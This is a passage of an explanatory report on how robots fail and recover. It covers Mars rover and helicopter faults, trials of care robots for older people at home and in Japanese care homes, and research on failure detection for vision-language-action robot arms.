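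Fault protection can help in unanticipated situations because it does not need to identify the cause of a problem. A low battery triggers the same response whatever drained it. But fault protection causes needless stops when its limits are too tight. In December 2021, Perseverance's arm halted because a sideways force exceeded its limit by one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple on Earth. Engineers found that the force varied with the rover's tilt and temperature, and raised the limit.

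### Spirit's memory fault

Spirit's signal dropped out 14 minutes early on January 21, 2004, the rover's 18th Martian day, or sol. The team first blamed bad weather at the ground station in Australia. Over the next day, some commands produced only a radio tone and others produced nothing. On sol 20, a longer transmission showed that the computer was restarting repeatedly and had probably not shut down for the night, so the battery was draining.

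Spirit stored its files in flash memory and an index of them in its much smaller working memory. The commercial file-management software never freed the index space used by deleted files, so the index could only grow. One wrong setting let it use up all the free working memory. Another made a program freeze instead of reporting an error when it couldn't get more memory. A health check detected the frozen program and restarted the computer, which rebuilt the index, filled the memory and froze again. The frozen program also blocked access to the files, so the shutdown routine waited for them indefinitely.

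One part of the fault protection was keeping the failure going, but other parts saved the rover. The software waited 15 minutes or an hour between restarts so that people could get a command through. When the battery ran low and the shutdown failed again, a separate circuit disconnected the battery. On sol 21 the team sent a command that made the computer start without its flash memory, which engineers called "crippled mode". Reeves and Neilson write that the mission might well have been lost without this option, which originated on an earlier mission, Mars Pathfinder.

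The team regained control in three sols, then spent the next 11 finding the cause, retrieving data, and erasing and rebuilding the file system. Normal science resumed on sol 33.

Some of the developers knew before the fault that the file software could keep taking memory. They had planned to study this, but the schedule was tight and they never finished. Data from a rehearsal before the landing showed free memory falling, but nobody analysed them in time. After the recovery, the team changed the software so that the rover would enter crippled mode by itself after repeated restarts, without waiting for a command from Earth.

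### Spirit in the sand

Spirit's second crisis began in spring 2009, when its wheels broke through a thin crust into soft sand at a place the team called Troy. The rover was driving backwards and dragging its right front wheel, whose motor had failed three years earlier. Engineers at JPL recreated the slope in a sandbox and spent months testing ways out with replica rovers. They began driving Spirit again in November, but a second wheel soon failed and the rover never got free.

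NASA gave up trying to free Spirit in January 2010, after about nine months, and planned to use it as a fixed science station. But the rover could not tilt its solar panels towards the low winter sun, and it sent its last signal that March. It had worked for more than six years on a mission planned to last 90 sols. Engineers could repair its memory fault by sending new software from Earth, but they had no way to replace its two failed wheels or change the sand it was stuck in.

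### Curiosity's drill

The Curiosity rover had drilled 15 samples when its drill began to fail in December 2016. NASA's *Curiosity’s New Drilling Technique* (2018) explains that the mechanism that moves the bit in and out of the rock did not respond to a command. Its motor had stalled, according to Spaceflight Now's *Scientists resume use of Curiosity rover’s drill and internal lab instruments*. Until then, the arm had steadied the drill by pressing two posts against the rock while this mechanism pushed the bit forward between them.

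To drill without the mechanism, engineers left the bit extended beyond the posts and used the whole arm to push it into the rock, much as a person leans on a hand drill. This was harder to control because the arm had five joints, while the mechanism had moved along one line. A force sensor in the arm made the method feasible by helping the arm correct sideways forces that might jam the bit. Until then, the sensor had mainly been used to stop the arm for the day if the load became excessive.

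The team practised on rocks on Earth with a near-twin of the rover. Curiosity first pressed its drill against the ground this way on October 17, 2017, Sky & Telescope reported. A test the following February made a hole too shallow for a full sample, according to JPL's *Curiosity Tests a New Way to Drill on Mars* (2018). The team drove the rover back down a ridge to reach a suitable rock, JPL's *Drilling Success* (2018) reports. On May 20, 2018, the rover drilled about 50 millimetres into the rock, named Duluth, and collected its first sample since October 2016.

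The broken mechanism had also helped deliver powder to the rover's laboratories, so engineers had to invent a second technique for that. They ran the drill backwards to let powder trickle out and used the cameras to estimate how much fell. The repair took about 17 months, during which the rover did other science. This was improvisation in the strict sense because it used the arm and its sensor for a new purpose, but people on Earth devised the solution.

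### InSight's mole

The InSight lander carried a self-hammering probe, nicknamed the mole, which was meant to pull temperature sensors at least three metres into the ground. Each blow of its internal hammer also produced a recoil, and the mole relied on friction with the surrounding soil to keep it from bouncing back. Spohn, Hudson and colleagues (2021), in *The InSight-HP3 Mole on Mars*, give a simple energy balance for the distance R that it advances with each blow:

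R = εE / (πr²σ)

E is the energy of the blow, ε the share of it that goes into pushing soil aside, r the mole's radius and σ the soil's resistance per unit area. The mole encountered both weak friction, which lets energy escape into recoil and in effect lowers ε, and stiffer soil, which raises σ.

The mole began hammering on March 1, 2019. Tests on Earth suggested that it would reach 70 centimetres after a few hundred blows. When it had not reached that depth after 3,881, the team guessed that it had hit gravel or a stone and ordered another 4,720 blows, without any sign of progress. Engineers used the lander's robotic arm to lift away the housing around the mole, photograph the hole, and work on the mole and soil with the arm's scoop. They found a crust of cohesive soil a few tens of centimetres thick, which did not collapse around the mole and grip it as loose sand would have. The team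 stopped after a last unaided attempt failed on January 9, 2021. The mole had got no deeper than about its own length of 40 centimetres.

The machine had met its formal requirements and delivered 12,000 blows on Mars without any sign of wear. But the requirements specified performance in substitutes for Martian sand, which the team chose to cover the soils it expected at the landing site. Earlier missions had found crusty soils on Mars with far more cohesion than sand, but the team did not expect them at this site. Spohn and colleagues conclude that more mass would have allowed a stronger hammer, less recoil and a heavier support structure. Limited money and time had also discouraged a redesign for difficult soils.

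The 22-month effort buried the mole completely, so it could still measure how heat moves through the top layer of soil. That was useful science, but the mole had been sent to measure heat from deep inside Mars and did not do so.

### Perseverance's empty tube and jammed pebbles

Perseverance first tried to collect a rock core in August 2021. The drill and storage machinery worked as intended, but the sealed tube contained no rock. From photographs and drilling data, the team concluded that the rock had crumbled into powder and small fragments, which stayed in the hole or the pile around it. The team then chose a harder rock and added a pause so they could inspect the tube before the rover sealed it. The rover collected a core about a month after the first attempt. It had many spare tubes, and scientists kept the empty one as a sample of Martian air.

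That December, the arm met unexpected resistance while passing a drill bit and a filled tube to the carousel that takes them inside the rover. The rover stopped and waited for instructions. Photographs showed that pebbles had fallen out of the tube and were blocking the carousel. The designers had built the carousel to work with some debris in it, but the team had never had to clear any on Mars. They tipped the rest of the core onto the ground, turned the carousel and moved the rover until those pebbles dropped out. The rover drilled the same rock again at the end of January, about a month after the jam.

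Emptying a tube later became a standard option. In May 2025, with few unused tubes left, the team introduced a procedure for dumping an unsealed core if they found a better rock.

### Ingenuity's last flight

The Ingenuity helicopter travelled to Mars with Perseverance. NASA planned up to five test flights in 30 days, but it made 72 over almost three years. It tracked pebbles and other features with a downward-looking camera to estimate its speed and position.

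NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes what went wrong on the Ingenuity Mars helicopter's sixth flight, in May 2021. About 54 seconds after take-off, a glitch in the stream of camera images made the helicopter rock back and forth by up to 20 degrees. It landed safely, largely because of backups in its design, according to Fierce Electronics' *Ingenuity Mars copter survives 6th flight glitch, lands safely*. Nobody on Earth could have helped because of the signal delay.

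Ingenuity's design margin did not save it on January 18, 2024. The helicopter climbed 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend after 19 seconds. About a second later, its navigation system could no longer find enough features on the smooth sand to track. By 32 seconds it was on the ground and out of contact. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) says the most likely explanation is that the helicopter hit a sloping ripple while moving sideways too fast, and that the impact made it pitch and roll so suddenly that its rotor blades snapped. JPL re-established contact the next day, but Ingenuity never flew again. According to SpaceNews, chief pilot Håvard Grip thought steep slopes might also have confused the navigation system.

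The danger was visible beforehand in a picture NASA published from the helicopter's 70th flight, on December 22, which showed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand it had yet crossed. The navigation system wasn't built for such terrain, but the effect was predictable. The investigation took most of a year and could help future aircraft, though this helicopter could not be repaired.

Perseverance ran into almost the same problem ten months later. On a 75-metre stretch with few visual features near the crater rim, its software for measuring movement from camera images failed 34 times, which was 42 percent of all such failures in the mission up to December 2025. Unlike Ingenuity, the rover could stop safely without this information, and it did so on that drive and again on the next. The planners knew that the ground was firm and that the rover could probably free itself even after spinning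 its wheels through 20 metres of travel, so they relaxed the rule to require the software to succeed only once every 20 metres. After another 26 metres, the rover reached ground with more features.

### Who supplied the resilience?

Apollo 13 is probably the most famous case of improvisation in space. After an oxygen tank exploded in April 1970, its three astronauts took refuge in the lunar module, which was designed to support two people for a short stay on the Moon. Carbon dioxide began to build up, and although the command module had plenty of filters, they were square and the lunar module's fittings were round. Engineers in Houston built an adapter from copies of things on board, including plastic bags, cardboard, tape and spacesuit hoses. They tested it and read the instructions to the crew, who took about an hour to build their own.

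People on Earth devised the solutions and the astronauts carried them out. A signal takes only 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so the two groups could talk through each step. Most of the Mars cases worked the same way, with a robot in place of the crew. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Case | Time taken | Outcome | Main source of resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
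| Spirit's memory | 15 sols | Full recovery | People, helped by the battery circuit and crippled mode |
| Spirit in sand | About 9 months | Never freed | People tried, but the rover had too few working wheels |
| Curiosity's drill | About 17 months | Drilling resumed | People, using the arm's spare strength and sensor |
| InSight's mole | About 22 months | Never reached its depth | People salvaged some science; the design had too little margin |
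| Perseverance's empty tube | About 1 month | A core from another rock | Spare tubes, and people's choice of rock |
| Perseverance's pebbles | About 1 month | Carousel cleared | People, helped by the carousel's tolerance of debris |
| Ingenuity's last flight | Seconds | Flying ended | None that could act in time |

None of these robots found a new way to reach its goal by itself. Engineers could work on the problems only because the robots stopped, stayed operational and sent data. These are well-known cases, not a random sample, and routine onboard recoveries attract little attention. Still, they qualify Sarathy and Scheutz's argument that space robots need resourcefulness of their own. The missions clearly needed resourcefulness, but people on Earth could supply it when there was time.

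Relying on people also has weaknesses. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left Perseverance's robotic operations team over the period they cover, a 53 percent reduction by their count, and that the project replaced only 40 percent of the lost staff because of budget cuts. In January 2025, wildfires near JPL halted the rover's operations for 12 days. Perseverance's mission was long enough to tolerate the delay, but a shorter mission might have lost much of its science.

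### What rovers now decide for themselves

On October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke the record for distance driven on another world (NASA, 2026). According to collectSPACE (2026), its total is 45.22 kilometres in five and a half years, a distance that took the Opportunity rover almost 15 years. The article attributes the pace largely to self-driving, which accounts for more than 90 percent of Perseverance's distance, compared with about 5 percent for Spirit and Opportunity.

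The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as self-driving. Maimone and colleagues also give it, but in their breakdown up to December 2025, the rover steered around obstacles by itself for 75 percent of the distance. For another 23 percent, it followed a path sent from Earth without acting on any hazards in its images. Even 75 percent is far higher than the share for the earlier rovers.

People still set Perseverance's destination, mark areas it must avoid and decide how much risk it may take. The software originally kept the rover off slopes steeper than 16 degrees, a limit based on tests of a stand-in for Curiosity in pure sand. For two months in 2024, steeper and rockier ground prevented any self-driving. Engineers then revised the limits and the software, and Perseverance became the first Mars rover to attempt slopes of more than 20 degrees autonomously. On one loose slope that autumn,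 its wheels slipped so much that several drives ended early. The planners tried driving across the slope, backwards, and both at once, until the rover reached firmer ground. At another site the wheels slipped by more than 94 percent, and the team gave up on reaching the rocks it wanted to study.

Small errors in a rover's estimated position add up over a drive, and eventually it has to stop for people to correct them. Perseverance can now correct its own position by matching its pictures to an orbital map, as it did on February 2, 2026, after driving itself 159 metres. The calculation ran on a commercial processor installed to communicate with Ingenuity. Engineers had found at least 46 unreliable bits in the processor's memory, so they wrote software that avoids the known bad areas, runs the calculation more than once and compares the answers. The first attempt that day failed a memory check,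 but the next two agreed and the rover accepted the result. It could do this without help from Earth because engineers had already diagnosed the memory problem.

Artificial intelligence has also started to do some of the route planning on Earth. On December 8 and 10, 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes that Anthropic's Claude models had planned from orbital images and slope data. Human planners normally choose the waypoints for these routes. Before sending the commands, engineers tested them on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. This approach could save planners time, but the AI worked on Earth, so it gave the rover no new way to handle unexpected problems during a drive.

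Work on fault diagnosis is less advanced. *AI Space Cortex* (2025) describes a scheme that would let the small rover on Japan's mission to the Martian moon Phobos detect and correct faults in its own movement, even during landing and deployment. The scheme builds on an exhaustive analysis of possible failures, so it works best on faults that somebody has listed. The paper also describes a method that chooses safe movements to help distinguish between suspected faults, such as a bad sensor and a bad thruster. On a spacecraft simulator, this method isolated faults faster than simpler methods and avoided collisions more reliably.

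Language models could help diagnose a wider range of faults. *Automating the Deep Space Network Data Systems* (2025) adapted one to analyse fault reports from the antennas that NASA uses to talk to distant spacecraft. The model runs on JPL's own servers, where people can check its results.

*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) tested a more ambitious use. In 180 queries, three models had to choose responses to ten spacecraft faults, given the signal delay and how quickly the situation would become critical. The researchers expected the models to agree more often on missions with a greater need for autonomy, but found only a weak correlation of 0.14, which could easily be chance with ten cases. Even when the models agreed, their choice could have been wrong. They also picked from a fixed list, whereas the engineers who rescued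 Curiosity's drill had to devise their own solution.

### Missions that cannot wait for Earth

Landing on Mars takes about seven minutes from the top of the atmosphere. At Mars's average distance, the signal that a lander has entered the atmosphere reaches Earth more than five minutes after the lander has touched down or crashed. Aircraft on other worlds face signal delays on every flight. Engineers from the Ingenuity team have proposed a larger helicopter, the Mars Chopper, that would fly up to three kilometres in a day. NASA's planned Dragonfly aircraft will fly on Saturn's moon Titan, where a signal from Earth takes more than an hour to arrive.

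Other missions have time to exchange messages, but not enough for a long investigation. The Soviet lander Venera 13 lasted 127 minutes in the heat and pressure of Venus in 1982. A battery-powered lander on Jupiter's moon Europa might last a few weeks, and signals would take roughly 35 to 52 minutes each way. Engineers could perhaps have fixed Spirit's memory fault within a few weeks, but not Curiosity's drill, which took them 17 months. Robots on such short missions need spare capacity or prepared responses on board, unless they can improvise.

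McBrayer and colleagues point out that controllers can pause a robot on Mars while the Sun blocks communications, but a crew's activities have to continue. Even with a working link, a single question and answer could take about 45 minutes. If carbon dioxide rose as it did on Apollo 13, the crew would probably have to design the adapter as well as build it.

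## What goes wrong when robots assist older people?

Engineers could spend 17 months on Curiosity's drill because nobody's health depended on it. When a care robot stops working, an older person may miss a meal or a dose of medicine that same day. A spouse or care worker usually has to deal with the problem, even though the robot is supposed to reduce their workload.

### Which robots people use, and which are on trial

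The harm a care robot can do depends largely on its physical abilities. Companions and reminder devices, such as the robotic baby seal Paro and the tabletop machine ElliQ, only talk, play videos or respond to touch, so their risks are mostly not physical. *Experts warn of new risks as humanoid robots enter personal spaces* (Yap, 2026) reports warnings about privacy, misinformation and emotional attachment. *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes interviews with South Koreans who live alone with a companion robot called Hyodol. They gained emotional support, but researchers also saw over-reliance, frustration and anxiety about having to look after the robot.

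Japanese figures on care robots include devices that few people would call robots. *Care robots*, a newsletter from The Caregiver Space, reports that two thirds of Japanese care homes have a "robot", but most of these are bed sensors, fall sensors, lifts and comfort toys.

Lifting aids, such as the Japanese device Hug, bear a person's weight. A care worker operates Hug, which puts soft arms under a person's armpits and lifts the person from a bed or chair. Other robots fetch and carry objects. Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026) describes a 1.2-metre robot at an Italian hospital that can bring a patient a bottle of water, guide patients to treatment or stand in for a doctor working remotely.

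General-purpose machines could in principle do all of this. One example is the Marquis family's robot, Robbie, a Stretch 4 with a wheeled base and a telescoping arm and gripper. The Californian company Hello Robot launched the model in May 2026 for nearly $30,000. 林 found that the company does not sell it to individuals for home use. Home use is limited to small trials with engineers and occupational therapists.

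Humanoids are at an earlier stage. APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a company press release, announces that a nursing home has been trying out a humanoid called cinnamon since July. The company describes the robot's patrol function as complete but has not yet developed a function to help with nurse calls. The release reports positive reactions from residents but does not state how many residents met the robot or how often it failed.

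The last column of the table is a judgement about the most likely harm.

| Kind of robot | Status in late 2026 | What a failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Companions and reminder devices | Regular use | Cause distress or a missed reminder |
| Monitoring devices | Regular use, especially in Japanese nursing homes | Leave a fall unnoticed |
| Lifting aids | Regular use in some care homes, with a carer present | Drop or bruise someone |
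| Carriers and fetchers | In use or on trial at individual sites | Spill a drink or bump into someone |
| Mobile arms and humanoids | Trials | Any of these; a humanoid could also fall on someone |

### How much of Robbie's work is autonomous?

Robbie has the body of a general-purpose robot but works mainly as a reminder device. O'Brien writes that the University of New Hampshire laboratory "piloted" it, which could mean that the laboratory controlled it remotely or ran a pilot project. Its routine, posted on the couple's wall, consists of exercise instructions, reminders about meals, medicine and the evening routine, and washing prompts that start only after Brian enters the bathroom. The robot delivers a drink only once in the article, at the university, with an engineer operating it.

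*Systematic Co-Design of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Innovations for Healthy Aging* (Arthanat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the laboratory's system works. Engineers first map the home, install sensors, record messages and enter rules for the person's care. Software then combines the sensor readings into a description of the current situation, such as "he is in the living room, the robot is on its charger, no alarm has sounded and it is time for exercise". A planner checks whether any care task is due. If so, the robot autonomously follows a branching plan of actions and checks, drives to the person and plays the message.

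Robbie probably works the same way, giving reminders autonomously and fetching things under a person's control, although the couples in the paper had the earlier Stretch 3 and no couple's ages match the Marquises'. Nobody has published how Robbie's working time divides between the two tasks.

Even the autonomous part has depended on people. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* (Sanborn, 2025) quotes the project's robotics lead, Momotaz Begum, calling the robot "a research prototype maintained by graduate students". By September 2026 UNH was reporting that the system ran on its own and needed no daily maintenance. That may reflect real progress, but it is the university's own account and doesn't give the number of breakdowns.

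### What makes homes hard

Arthanat and colleagues studied five couples who had the robot for one to six months. Four couples included someone with dementia. The fifth, who had volunteered to test an early prototype, made most of the complaints about movement. The robot got stuck on rugs, ran in circles, bumped into things and moved unpredictably. Its navigation was also disrupted when housekeeping staff moved the couple's furniture. The couple also worried about tripping over the robot at night.

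Other couples reported that the robot failed to reach its charger, became too quiet to hear and stopped during a power cut. In response, the team improved its navigation and added an extra docking sensor, external speakers and remote monitoring. However, the engineers still might not be able to see that something had gone wrong if the internet connection was lost.

Some of the carers felt they had to "baby-sit" the robot. People also rescued the robots at the World Trade Center and on Mars, but that was part of the rescuers' and engineers' jobs. In a home, each rescue takes up some of the time the robot was meant to save.

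Robots that fetch and carry things would face more problems. Many depth cameras measure the light that objects reflect, so they can miss a clear drinking glass or misjudge its distance. Soft objects such as blankets change shape when a gripper pulls them, and a cat can lie down in a doorway that was clear a minute earlier. Poor lighting causes trouble even in simulation. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a robot failed to find a mug in a dark office.

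These difficulties remain when people control the robot remotely. For *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), researchers remotely operated an early Stretch robot in an assisted living facility to deliver cups of water and pick things up from the floor. The robot's camera did not show the operators enough and its speaker was too quiet, so the researchers added three cameras and another speaker.

People's behaviour is the hardest part to predict. One carer in New Hampshire did not want a reminder to disturb his wife if she was asleep. One man could not keep up with an instruction video, and another carer said the robot was no use with a person who resisted. The team replaced some fixed reminder times with triggers, such as the person waking up. It had excluded people who did not comply, or whose history of aggression put them or the equipment at risk, so its results probably understate how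 often people with dementia refuse a robot's help.

Carers can also behave unexpectedly. One carer often watched the robot deliver its reminders without acting on them, apparently because he thought the trial was only testing whether the robot worked. On those occasions, the care wasn't provided even though the robot was working correctly.

Robots can also fail to understand what older people say. In *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2025) tested a therapy robot with five people with dementia and three professionals. The robot's speech recognition often failed to understand the people with dementia. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends switching to large on-screen prompts when speech fails. Although this helps people who can read and follow the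 prompts, it doesn't help someone who can't explain that they feel faint.

### Bringing water for tablets

Suppose a robot has to bring water to a woman with mild dementia so that she can take her evening tablets. This example is invented, but several of the surprises in it resemble the problems above.

| Step | Possible surprise | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the moment | She is asleep, or has already taken the tablets | A disturbed night, or a double dose |
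| Finding the water | Someone has moved the bottle, or the kitchen is dark | A long delay, or the wrong drink |
| Carrying it | A rug, a cat or a chair is in the way | Water on the floor, on which she slips |
| Handing it over | She leans on the robot's arm to get up | A fall |
| Checking the result | She puts the tablets in her pocket and says she took them | A missed dose that the record shows as taken |
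| Noticing other trouble | She is dizzy and cannot explain it | A repeated reminder when she needs a person |

A better arm would help with the middle steps. The early Stretch could lift only 1.5 kilograms, so leaning on its arm would be dangerous. A stronger arm might hold steady. But the most serious medical errors could occur at the beginning and end, when the robot hardly needs to move.

A false record is particularly dangerous because it can stop anyone else from checking. In HomeLoop, the simulated robot sometimes put a mug on the dining table and reported that it was on the coffee table. The same mistake with medicine could be serious. One New Hampshire carer asked how the robot would check whether somebody had taken their tablets. The team added software that recognises activities from camera images, and a checklist for the couple to fill in. But the families did not accept cameras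 in bedrooms and bathrooms, where many people keep their tablets, and a checklist depends on someone's memory.

Improvisation could introduce new risks. A robot that can't find the usual bottle might resourcefully bring a mug of water instead, with no information that the person has difficulty swallowing and needs a special cup or thickened drinks. The substitution is safe only if the robot's software includes the reason for the original choice.

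Making the task easier might work better. The Stretch 4 can hold out a bottle with a straw, which avoids open cups and clear glasses. A carer could also leave a bottle beside the woman's chair before going out. The robot would then only have to remind her, instead of finding, carrying and handing over the bottle, but it would still be unclear whether she had swallowed the tablets.

*Assist-As-Needed* (2025) describes a robot that helps people take their medicines, giving more or less help depending on what each person can do. The researchers tested it with healthy adults and people involved in dementia care. Both groups can judge whether the instructions are clear, but healthy adults are unlikely to hide a tablet or forget they have already taken one.

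### What the home trials found

Three of the five New Hampshire couples provided results on goals they had set themselves. In one home, after four months, a man with mild dementia was taking his medicine most of the time without his wife's prompting. He could also make coffee without help three or four days a week by following a video on the robot's screen. In another home, cameras linked to the robot detected a person at high risk of falling who was trying to get out of bed. The robot warned the person to stay put and alerted the carer. This worked both times it happened, which is encouraging, but two cases are too few to show how often the system would miss an attempt.

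The team combined each couple's goals into one score:

Overall score = 50 + 10 Σwᵢxᵢ / √(0.7 Σwᵢ² + 0.3 (Σwᵢ)²)

Here xᵢ is the carer's rating for goal i, from −2 (much worse than expected) to +2 (much better), and wᵢ is the goal's weight. A score of 50 means the couple did as well as expected overall. The weight is often the goal's importance multiplied by its difficulty, which gives the first couple a score of about 58 after three months. However, the team had lowered that couple's activity target from three or four days a week to one. If the old target had applied to both walking and exercise, and the couple had rated themselves −1 on each, the same behaviour would have scored about 42. Lowering the target may have been sensible for them, but it makes the score weak evidence that the robot helped.

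The ratings can also fail to reflect a burden on the person receiving care. One couple gave the top rating to a reminder about dressing properly for walks. In Sanborn's article, a participant who had asked for a daily reminder about suitable shoes later found it intrusive because he already knew what to wear. He may be one of that couple.

*Novel Socially Assistive Robot for Alzheimer's and Dementia Home Care* (Downs, 2026) reports on two couples from the same project who used the robot for at least three months. Their goals closely match those of Arthanat's first two couples, so the two studies should probably count as one. Downs concluded that the robot eased the carers' burden but did not perform as well as a human carer, and suggested that occupational therapists could also encourage the use of reminder apps or Amazon's Alexa. None of these studies compared the robot with a cheap speaker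 giving the same reminders, so it's unclear how much the robot's ability to move adds.

A different robot ran therapy sessions by itself for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia. In *Co-STAR*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) found that the participants completed nearly half of the scheduled daily sessions, more than is typical when family carers lead the therapy. But family members often had to help start the sessions.

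There is less evidence on robots that give physical help at home. Henry Evans, who is paralysed, used a Stretch robot at his home in California to scratch his head and feed himself. The University of Illinois reports that he and his wife Jane valued it highly but did not find it indispensable, since an aide could have done the same things. Scratching an itch without asking anyone is a benefit, even if the robot saves nobody any time. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) mentions a feeding robot from Cornell University that spent a month in a home, but gives no results.

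### Extra work in a Japanese care home

James Wright spent seven months at a Japanese care home he calls Sakura, which had 37 care staff and 80 residents. The residents' average age was 89, and more than half used wheelchairs. Sakura was trying out three robots: Hug for lifting, Paro for comfort, and Pepper, a humanoid that helped with recreation. Wright had already spent three months with the engineers running what he described to AAGE's *Relatives and Robots* as the world's biggest care robot project.

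Wright found that the robots gave staff more tasks, took some of the skill out of their work and raised overall costs. The extra tasks, which he lists in a passage quoted by Asian Robotics Review, included moving, cleaning and starting up the robots, explaining them to residents, monitoring them and putting them away. None of these tasks is a malfunction, so they would not have appeared in a breakdown log like the ones Carlson compiled for rescue robots.

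Staff were especially reluctant to use the lifting robot. They felt that touching and joking with residents while lifting them by hand helped them feel secure, and many thought it disrespectful to leave this to a machine. Practice may make a difference. At another facility that had used Hug for more than two years, researchers found that carers had lower heart rates and talked more with residents during lifts. But a facility that disliked the device would probably have abandoned it long before then. Wright's interviews suggest that such abandonment is common. At several other care homes that had bought robots, staff and residents had largely stopped using them within a few months.

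Results from larger studies are more favourable. Stanford University (2026) reports that robot adoption in Japanese nursing homes was associated with 28 percent more care workers, 39 percent more nurses and less difficulty keeping staff. I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention* describes data from 265 homes that answered surveys in 2020 and 2022. Better retention was associated mainly with monitoring robots, a category that includes bed sensors.

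These findings can be reconciled with Wright's. A bed sensor stays in place and can save a night worker a round of checks, whereas someone has to fetch, operate and supervise a lifting robot or a Pepper. Homes that employ more people after buying robots may need some of them for the extra work the robots create. The studies also report associations, which could arise because well-run homes with growing budgets are more likely both to buy robots and to keep their staff. The surveys are much better evidence of what is typical than fieldwork in one care home, but Wright's fieldwork shows more about what staff do with the robots.

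### Nobody knows the rate of serious harm

There appears to be no public figure for how often care robots seriously injure people at home. The New Hampshire paper describes collisions and fears of tripping but gives no count of injuries. The studies of Japanese nursing homes are about staffing. A useful rate would need both an injury count and the total time people spent around the robots.

The five New Hampshire trials add up to 15 months of use. If such a robot seriously injured someone once a year on average, the chance of seeing no serious injuries in 15 months would be e^(−15/12), or about 29 percent, so an injury-free record in these trials would be weak evidence of safety. Older people also often fall without a robot nearby, so researchers would need to compare homes with and without one to find out whether it causes or prevents falls.

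### The need for care and what people want

In Japan, 30 percent of people were 65 or older in 2025, according to APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users when privacy, safety, and trust are ensured* reports a possible shortage of around 570,000 care workers there by 2040. In the United States, Sanborn reports, in-home help costs families an average of nearly $6,000 a month. A Stretch 4 robot costs about as much as five months of that help, not counting the graduate students' time, but it replaces only a small part of what a carer does.

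In September 2026, researchers at Kyung Hee University in South Korea asked 104 people aged 65 or older about robots and related technology. The Korea Daily reports that 32.7 percent wanted safety checks while they used the bathroom or bathed, and 30.8 percent wanted help getting to the bathroom at night. The most common worry, at 41.3 percent, was that the technology would be hard to use. Some also worried about a robot touching them (31.7 percent) or worried that fewer people would visit (29.8 percent).

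The same institute surveyed 115 nursing home workers, who most wanted help with moving people. They rated this the heaviest part of their work, at 72.3 points out of 100. In addition, 39.1 percent wanted a robot that could walk beside residents and keep them from falling. Both groups want robots to help prevent falls, which is one of the most dangerous jobs to give a robot. It would have to react within a second or so when a person loses their balance, often in a small wet room where families don't want cameras.

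The New Hampshire carers had more modest wishes, mainly help with medicine reminders and what one called "repetitive trivial tasks". They would trust the robot with selected jobs or for a limited time, and one said she did not expect to leave her husband with it for three days. Brenda Marquis relies on Robbie in much the same way when she goes out. This much trust seems reasonable given the evidence so far, provided the person at home can safely wait for her to return.

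A shortage of care workers means too few people to lift, wash, dress and feed older people. The demographic argument for robots is strongest for these tasks, but they are the ones today's robots do least. Most of the home trials tested reminders and conversation, and the lifting aids already in regular use still need a worker beside them.

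## How can a robot notice a failure and recover from it?

A robot that noticed and corrected its own failures would need less help from engineers on Earth or carers at home. Most recent research on the problem uses vision-language-action models (VLAs) to control robot arms that move objects on a table, so it applies only indirectly to robots working in rubble, on Mars or in a bathroom.

### The loop and its weakest point

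Suppose a robot has to put a mug on a shelf, but its gripper closes beside the mug instead of around it. A full recovery takes seven steps.

| Step | With the mug | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | A closed gripper should be holding a weight | The software has no prediction about the thing that went wrong |
| Compare | The force sensor reads almost zero | No sensor registers the difference |
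| Decide | The grasp has failed | The threshold is too strict or too loose |
| Find the cause | The mug slid when a finger touched it | Several causes look alike |
| Choose a recovery | Open the gripper, back off and try again | The retry knocks the mug over |
| Check | The weight stays on the sensor during a small lift | The mug is close to the gripper, and the software accepts that as a grasp |
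| Resume | Carry the mug to the shelf | The arm is in a position that the VLA rarely met in training |

A VLA does not normally contain this loop. It produces a few movements at a time without separately checking whether the last ones worked. As a result, the arm may carry on to the destination with an empty gripper after a missed grasp, as Peng, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *FoRe*. They suggest that the VLA relies too much on the arm's position. In the training recordings, a raised arm with a closed gripper was always holding something, so the next movement was always to carry it.

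A silent failure is one that the robot treats as a success. Detection is the worst step to fail, because none of the later steps in recovery then happens. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) measured the effect of detection errors in a system where one model issues commands and a success detector reports when each is complete. The researchers deliberately corrupted the detector's reports. An error rate of 10 percent did no harm, but at 30 and 50 percent, false reports of success hurt performance drastically, probably because the system moved on to the next command. Missed successes did only moderate damage. The researchers warn that real detectors may do worse, since a detector that misses a success once will probably miss it again a moment later because the image has hardly changed.

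### Four ways to detect trouble

The simplest detector is a check that an engineer writes by hand. In FoRe, the software reports a failed grasp if the gripper is being commanded to hold something but the force on it is at or below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold for each robot set-up by studying its force readings. Such a check takes little computation and is easy to understand, but it detects only a failure that the engineer anticipated.

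Measures of novelty don't need a list of failures. The software records the VLA's internal signals during successful work, then raises an alarm when the current signals differ too much from them. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found that such a method could detect failures without having seen any examples of them. This is attractive for unanticipated situations, but *VLA-Scope* (2026) points out that a VLA may succeed in unfamiliar conditions, and it uses one stage to recognise an unfamiliar scene and another to predict failure. A robot can also fail in a familiar scene, so *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a novelty measure with a check on whether the VLA's successive plans agree where they overlap.

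A third kind of detector learns from both successes and failures. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on a VLA's internal signals to produce a failure score s at each moment t. It raises an alarm when

s(t) > μ(t) + h(t)

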